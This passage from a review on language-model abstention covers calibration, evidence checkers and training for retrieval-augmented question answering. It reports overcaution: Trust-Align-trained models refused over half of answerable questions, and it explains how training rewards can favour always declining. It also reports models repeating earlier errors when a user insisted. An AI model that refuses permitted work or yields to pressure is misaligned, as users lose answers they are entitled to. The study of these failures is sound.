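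They also tested whether Gemma's internal activity contained information about correctness that affected abstention separately from confidence. After they accounted for confidence, the remaining information predicted abstention with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here an abstention, above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma's abstentions apparently reflected low confidence and no additional information about whether it was wrong, so it would still give a wrong answer when it was confident.

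A model can abstain often and still be only a little more accurate on the questions it answers. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer every question. Some of its abstentions may have been a response to the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

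Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined whether models respond to the penalty for a mistake. The prompts used a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. If a model's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. To follow this rule, a model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of *p*, and compare that estimate with *t*.

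Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With *t* at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

A model that could identify exactly which of its answers were right would also ignore the threshold, because every *p* would be 0 or 1. But it would abstain only on its errors, and these models got 39 to 65 per cent of the questions wrong when they had to answer. An abstention rate of 91 per cent is far too high for that explanation. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Their response to the threshold scored 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following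 the rule exactly, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only reason they failed.

Larger models may do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold *t* rose, but at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than if they had always abstained.

### Is confidence a kind of self-knowledge?

A defender of these tests could reply that an imperfect confidence signal is still useful self-knowledge. People also judge whether they are likely to be wrong by how sure they feel. If low confidence predicts errors, a system can use it to send difficult questions to a person, whether or not the model has some deeper awareness of its mistakes.

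There is good evidence that models have a signal of whether their answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers a model rated as more likely true than not, with a P(True) above 0.5, were substantially more accurate than its answers in general, especially in larger models. On the questions that Kumaran and colleagues used for calibration, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-4o should have avoided many more errors by withholding its least confident answers than it did by choosing when to abstain. Its confidence was apparently more informative than its abstentions, so a test that counts only abstentions can underestimate self-knowledge too.

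*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game that tests whether a model can tell which questions it would get wrong. The model first answers a set of questions alone. Later it receives each question again and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose past results it has seen. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right the first time reached at most 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge and 0 none. Even this may overstate self-knowledge, because features such as question length also help to predict success.

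*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) makes a related distinction. A model may contain information about its errors, and sometimes use it, but be unable to access it when assessing its own reasoning. If so, asking a model whether it is wrong and observing its behaviour are different tests, and a model may fail one but pass the other.

It is less clear that P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows, because low confidence could just mean that a question is hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data, using only questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, by 5.5 percentage points for one model and 6.8 for the other. So P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

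Later work reached similar results with newer models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether they and each other would answer correctly. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting Llama's success, and the same was true for Qwen's. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models better, probably because it knew more of the answers. Predicting a model's errors seems to depend more on knowing the subject than on being that model.

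Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide some self-knowledge, because models get many of the same questions right and wrong. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. Where only one of the two models was right, it gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions but none on maths. A model may well have some private indication of whether it has retrieved a fact from memory.

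If the goal is only to reduce errors, a model that recognises hard questions is nearly as useful as one that knows when it would be wrong. But recognising hard questions doesn't show that a model knows its own errors, because an outside observer could often predict them just as well.

### Evidence against a model's own errors

Few tests use the model's own mistakes as test items. Most planted errors come from a dataset or another model and may look less convincing than a mistake the model would make itself. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model replaced 99 per cent of answers to unrelated questions, 93 per cent of answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and only 75 per cent of plausible wrong answers. A model's own mistakes are presumably among the answers it finds most plausible, so it may replace them less often than planted errors.

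Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, asked four open models 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus without any documents and kept the wrong answers. They then asked those questions again with one of four kinds of evidence:

- none;
- neutral passages, which were on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one;
- partial passages, which came from relevant documents but did not contain the right answer;
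- complete passages, which included the right answer.

Each kind had four versions of the conversation: one with no earlier answer, one with the model's wrong answer given as a hedged guess, one with the same answer stated confidently, and one with a user who insisted on it. The passages for a given question were the same in each version, so only the earlier answer differed. The table shows how often the models abstained with neutral passages, averaged over these versions, and how often they were right with complete passages.

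| Model | Abstains, neutral passages (%) | Right, no earlier answer (%) | Right, confident earlier answer (%) | Right, user insists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6 | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

When given complete passages, three of the models almost always corrected their mistakes. Nemotron, however, repeated its earlier error in 27.5 per cent of replies when the error appeared as a confident answer, and in 49.1 per cent when the user insisted on it. When gpt-oss lost correct answers under an insistent user, it abstained more often than it agreed with the user. It may have abstained because the user had asked it to confirm a claim it couldn't confirm, so even these abstentions do not clearly show that it doubted its own answer.

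The neutral passages are a better test of this inference. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it saw these passages without its earlier wrong answer. When the researchers added that answer as a confident statement, Gemma repeated the error on 160 of them, or 42 per cent, even though the evidence was no better. Abstaining had looked like recognition of its own ignorance, but it didn't stop Gemma from accepting its earlier mistake in these cases.

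Correcting an error is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. If a passage states the right answer, a model can copy it without judging its earlier one. The earlier answer was also always wrong in this part of the experiment, so a model that always abandoned its earlier answers would have done well. Replaying right answers as well as wrong ones would test whether the model can tell them apart.

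### A test that would support the inference

A better test would start by asking each question several times without passages, to establish what the model remembers and which mistakes it tends to make. The tester would then ask the same question with complete, missing and false evidence, once with an option to abstain and once without. The reply without that option shows whether the answer would have been wrong. The tester would need to repeat these trials several times too, because adding an option to abstain can change which answer the model prefers. When Kumaran and colleagues added one, GPT-4o still preferred its original choice among the four real options in only 82 per cent of cases.

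The comparison has to be separate for each kind of evidence. Suppose a model declines 10 per cent of questions with sufficient evidence and 80 per cent of those with insufficient evidence, whether or not its answer would be right. The table shows how many questions it declines in a made-up test with 100 questions of each kind.

| Evidence | Declined when the answer would be right | Declined when the answer would be wrong |
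|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Insufficient | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Both together | 41 of 130 (32%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |

Within each row, the model declines questions it would get wrong at the same rate as questions it would get right, so its decisions don't show that it knows when it would be wrong. In the combined figures, it declines 70 per cent of the questions it would get wrong and 32 per cent of those it would get right. This difference arises only because the model declines more often when the evidence is insufficient, which is also when its answers are more likely to be wrong.

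The test should also penalise both wrong answers and needless abstentions. Under the scoring rule that Moon used, with *t* at 0.5, this model would score an average of 0.67 points per question, more than always answering (0.65) or always abstaining (0.50). But it would score 0.86 with sufficient evidence, less than the 0.90 for always answering, and 0.48 with insufficient evidence, less than the 0.50 for always abstaining. Its overall gain therefore comes from judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and it does worse when it would have to judge whether its own answer is right. Repeating the test at several values of *t*, with the same reply options each time, would show whether the model responds to the penalties or only to being allowed to abstain.

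The test should include questions that the model answers correctly and questions that it gets wrong, and a second model of similar ability should have the opposite result on some of them. The tester could then train the second model to predict the first model's errors from the same questions and passages. If, within each kind of evidence, the first model's abstentions predict its errors better than the second model does, question difficulty alone would be unlikely to explain the result. For false evidence, a fair comparison uses questions that the first model can answer from memory.

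## Do separate checkers and special training help?

In most of the tests so far, the model that writes the answer must also detect the fault in the evidence. Developers can instead give that job to a separate checker, or train the answering model to decline more reliably. Either change usually reduces the number of wrong answers, but so would declining questions at random. The system does better than random only if it declines a larger share of the questions it should decline than of the ones it should answer.

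### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a checker, which they call an automatic rater. It reads the question and the passages but not the answer. They prompt it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, work through them in order, and then label the context sufficient or insufficient. It agreed with people on 93 per cent of 115 test cases from 2024 when the prompt included a worked example, and on 87 per cent without one. The cases were deliberately hard, and the insufficient contexts often mentioned the person or thing in the question. With so few cases, the true figures could be several points higher or lower.

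The simplest way to use the rater is to decline every question whose context it labels insufficient, but this would discard many correct answers. On MuSiQue, it labelled 55.4 per cent of the contexts insufficient. GPT-4o answered 83.4 per cent of the questions with sufficient contexts correctly, and 61.4 per cent of those with insufficient ones. For every 100 questions, the rule would therefore keep about 37 correct answers and discard about 34, while preventing at most 21 wrong ones.

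Declining to answer whenever the evidence is insufficient loses fewer correct answers when the model can't fill the gaps itself. People labelled the evidence insufficient in 52 of the 115 hard cases. Declining all 52 would have prevented 21 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and lost 5 correct ones.

### Combining the label with confidence

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's confidence in its answer, a method they call selective generation. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers and the probability that each is right. For open models, they sample 20 answers and have the model judge whether they are correct. The label comes from a cheaper rater, which reads long contexts in chunks and accepts the context if any chunk is sufficient. It can therefore miss evidence split between chunks.

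A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into a probability, then combines the two. If *c* is the confidence and *s* is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 for an insufficient one, the estimated probability of a right answer is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*s*

The weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from questions with known answers. The system answers if *p* is above a threshold that the developer chooses. The table uses made-up weights of −2, 4 and 1 and a threshold of 0.7.

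| Context | Proposed answer | *c* | *s* | *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1969 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | answer |
| Birth year missing | 1969, from memory | 0.9 | 0 | 0.83 | answer |
| Birth year missing | 1970, a guess | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | decline |
| False birth year | 1972 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | answer |

In the second row, *z* is −2 + 4 × 0.9 + 0, or 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. The system keeps the remembered answer, which the simple rule would have discarded.

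The comparison is between systems that answer the same share of questions, so the measured gains don't come from extra caution. On HotpotQA, adding the label to confidence raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70 per cent of the questions, and by over 10 per cent for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4 per cent of the questions right, the regression gave the label no weight and used confidence alone.

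### RINSE

RINSE, the scorer by Chen and colleagues that appeared in earlier comparisons, also judges the evidence before any answer exists. It combines three small readers:

- The first splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in any passage. It should give a low score if nothing in the *Parasite* context matches "born".
- The second looks for a phrase in each passage that could be the answer and compares its score with the score for "no answer".
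- The third is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE measures how closely its internal activity resembles the pattern for sufficient contexts in the training data.

A larger set of passages tends to get a higher raw score, whether or not it is sufficient. RINSE therefore subtracts the score expected for a context with *n* passages. If *h* is a reader's raw score, *e*(*n*) is this expected score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in training, the total is:

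RINSE score = sum over the three readers of (*h* − *e*(*n*) − μ) ÷ σ

The table gives pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. Self-RAG, the best earlier method, uses a model trained to judge whether each passage is relevant.

| Method | Average of six datasets | Lowest | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.813 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 (NeoQA) | 0.800 |
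| Self-RAG | 0.746 | 0.644 (NeoQA) | 0.674 |

On SQuAD 2.0, both Self-RAG (0.752) and GPT-6 Luna (0.799) beat RINSE. The unanswerable questions in that dataset reuse the passage's words, which makes the first reader nearly useless. RINSE also gets worse as contexts grow. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each pair, RINSE's average score fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and its score on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790. The cue audit suggests that part of the 0.925 on IIRC came from differences in passage count.

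RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is partly due to Luna's yes-or-no labels, which produced ties that RINSE's graded score avoids. The small Qwen2.5 1.5B model scored 0.540 when it produced labels in the same way, but 0.664 with a shorter prompt and a score based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Luna might well match or beat RINSE if it also gave a graded score. RINSE needs much less computation, though, taking a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

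A checker that ranks evidence well can still make poor decisions about which questions to let through. Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the twelve models they had instructed to reply "unanswerable", so that a model saw only the questions whose evidence passed. The average answer rate fell from 63.6 to 51.1 per cent with insufficient evidence, and from 86.1 to 78.3 per cent with sufficient evidence. RINSE therefore stopped about 20 per cent of the answers it should have stopped and 9 per cent of those it should have let through. This is better than blocking answers at random, but if nine in ten contexts were sufficient, then in every 1,000 questions it would block about 70 answers with sufficient evidence and only 12 or 13 without it.

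### Changing the names

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an answer depends on the passages by changing the names and dates in them. A program replaces the names of people, organisations and places with invented ones, in both the question and the passages, and shifts dates by up to ten years. The model answers the altered question, and the program translates the answer back. With the full *Parasite* context, 1969 might become 1974, and the model should answer "1974". The program does this three times and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the translated answers match it.

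One question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says only that he was a winger for much of his career, and the model answered "winger". When the names were replaced with invented ones, the model replied two times out of three that there was no information, so the system abstained.

With GPT-5.1, this method declined 70.1 per cent of the FaithEval questions that lacked evidence, compared with 5.1 per cent for the model alone. It declined only 0.5 per cent of the questions in MIRAGE, which combines several question-answering datasets. A check based on Joren and colleagues' rater declined 70.7 per cent of the same FaithEval questions, but also 49.6 per cent of those in MIRAGE. The method therefore seems to help identify missing evidence rather than simply make the model decline more often, although testing the same questions with and without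 evidence would show this more clearly than comparing two different datasets.

Some of the reported improvement, however, must come from something other than the method, perhaps a difference in the prompts. The method can only keep or withhold an answer, so it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Yet GPT-5.1's accuracy on MIRAGE rose from 91.3 to 93.0 per cent even though almost no answers were withheld.

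Nguyen and colleagues also picked 200 unanswerable questions that the rater and another method both favoured answering. Their own method declined 71 per cent of these, compared with 11 per cent for the rater-based check. Their method therefore catches some cases the others miss, but choosing the questions this way guaranteed that the others would do badly.

The method works best for questions about named people, places and organisations. It leaves film and book titles unchanged, so a model could still recall the real director's birth year from the title "Parasite".

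### Training on matched contexts

Training a model on examples of abstention doesn't always make it abstain more. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For 400 of the questions with insufficient contexts, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8 to 2.2 per cent, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 per cent. Training on ordinary answers alone eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples had only a small effect. The researchers kept the version of the model with the most right answers, which may have favoured one that rarely abstained.

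Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, train on three versions of the context for each question. One has passages that support the answer, another adds conflicting passages, and the last keeps only the added passages. The model learns to give the right answer in the first two cases and to reply "Insufficient information" in the last. If ℓ is the penalty for giving the target response a low probability, the training minimises:

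ℓ(answer, support) + ℓ(answer, support and conflict) + 0.5 × ℓ(decline, no support)

They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 such sets and tested it on 863 other questions from four datasets. The table compares the full method with versions that omit parts of it.

| Training | Right with support (%) | Answers without support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, but an instruction to abstain | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Only contexts with support | 66.1 | 100 |
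| Only contexts without support | 0 | 0 |
| All three, with unsupporting passages from other questions | 65.6 | 66.6 |
| All three, as designed | 66.1 | 0 |

A model trained only on contexts without support declined every question. The full method stopped all the unsupported answers and lost almost no correct ones. It worked nearly as well when a different kind of search engine supplied the passages, with the model answering 0.1 per cent of the unsupported questions.

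However, the model learned only a narrow skill. When a multi-hop context contained only one of the supporting passages, the model still answered 83.1 per cent of the time. It also answered 76.5 to 99.3 per cent of the time when given artificial contexts that were insufficient in other ways, some of which used negation. It may have learned to check whether any supporting passage is present, not whether the passages are enough. If so, it would probably answer the *Parasite* question when the passage about the director is there but the birth year is missing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is specific to searches that miss the supporting evidence.

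### Training on memory and passages together

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sort the training questions by whether the model's memory contains the answer and whether the retrieved passages do. They count an answer as remembered only if the model gets it right in all ten attempts without passages.

| Memory | Passages | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the answer | Hold the answer | Answer |
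| Holds the answer | Lack the answer | Answer from memory |
| Lacks the answer | Hold the answer | Answer from the passages |
| Lacks the answer | Lack the answer | "I don't know" |

In the last case, the training penalises even a right answer, to discourage lucky guesses. The training in the second row does the opposite of Regime Boundary Alignment, which trains a model to decline when the passages lack support, even if it remembers the answer. Comparing the two methods' scores therefore can't show which is better.

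ERA also gives extra weight to training examples where two estimates disagree. One small added network sees only the question, and another sees the passages too. Each divides its belief between "the passages support an answer" (*s*), "they do not" (*u*) and uncertainty (*v*), which add up to 1. With subscript 1 for the first network and 2 for the second, the formulas are:

conflict = *s*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*s*₂

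weight = 1 + conflict × (1 − *v*₂)

Suppose the first network's beliefs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second's are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The conflict is 0.48 + 0.02, or 0.50, and the example gets a weight of 1.45. If the second network were completely uncertain, the weight would stay at 1.

The next table compares ERA with DTA, an earlier method that uses the same four groups. The overall score combines the quality of answers and abstentions.

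| Measure | Qwen3-8B, DTA → ERA | Llama 3.1 8B, DTA → ERA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.465 → 0.545 | 0.524 → 0.604 |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 0.436 → 0.622 | 0.490 → 0.537 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 0.476 → 0.408 | 0.596 → 0.759 |
| Abstentions that were justified | 0.566 → 0.715 | 0.481 → 0.506 |

Dividing the third row by the fourth gives a figure proportional to the number of abstentions. By this measure, Qwen abstained about a third less with ERA than with DTA, so greater caution can't explain its higher score. It answered many more questions correctly, but it also answered more that it should have declined. Llama abstained about a fifth more often with ERA, and about half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered from memory or the passages.

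### When training teaches only caution

In DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues tested models trained with Trust-Align, separately from the Trust-Align developers' own experiments. Trust-Align teaches a model to cite its passages and to refuse when they lack the answer. The training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0 to 89.7 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the trained models attempted only 43.6 and 42.7 per cent of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7 per cent. The search had found the needed passage for 91 per cent of these questions, so failed searches explain few of the refusals. On the benchmark's balanced F1, the two trained models would score about 0.57 and 0.56, below the 0.67 for a model that never abstains.

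*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) offers a reason why training can have this effect. The model earns a reward just by declining when the evidence is insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient it has to accept the question and answer it correctly. Suppose half the training contexts are insufficient, each correct refusal or correct answer earns 1 point, and the model can't yet tell the contexts apart. Always declining earns an average of 0.5 points, while always answering earns only half the model's accuracy on sufficient contexts. To counter this, the paper proposes adding irrelevant passages to sufficient contexts, so that the model also learns to answer from messy evidence.

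### False but complete evidence

Nearly all of these results concern missing evidence. None of RINSE's six datasets contains planted false answers, and its readers would presumably score a context with the year 1972 much like one with 1969. Joren and colleagues' rater counts the false context as sufficient by definition. With selective generation, the model could still decline to answer if the conflict with its memory lowered its confidence, but Joren and colleagues did not test this separately.

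Nguyen and colleagues used only the FaithEval questions that lack evidence, not those with false passages. Their method could make results worse when a passage gives a false birth year, such as 1972 instead of 1969. If the model accepts 1972, its answers will follow the altered dates and pass the check. But if it rejects the passage and correctly answers "1969" from memory, its answers to the altered versions will probably translate back to 1972, and the system will withhold the right answer.

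The training methods might help more, though there is little evidence. Some of the passages added in Regime Boundary Alignment may support a wrong answer, in which case the model learns to decline when it sees only those passages. Li and colleagues don't report results for such cases separately. ERA treats a passage with only a false answer as lacking the answer, so it trains the model to answer from memory or abstain. ERA did better overall than DTA on a test set about news events, for which Shin and colleagues made altered passages, but they don't give a separate score for false passages either. FutureBench's matched true and false passages would be a suitable test for both methods.

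*SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a checker that can detect disagreement between passages. It classifies each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral towards a proposed answer, then combines the results. If one passage gives a birth year of 1972 and another gives 1969, the checker can report a contradiction rather than a lack of evidence. But if only the false passage gives a birth year, the checker will treat "1972" as supported.

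GRAB-RAG provides the clearest measurements for false passages. Its two-pass checks stopped many false answers but also many correct ones. Setiawan adds that the second check fails when the model has learned the same wrong answer that the passage gives.
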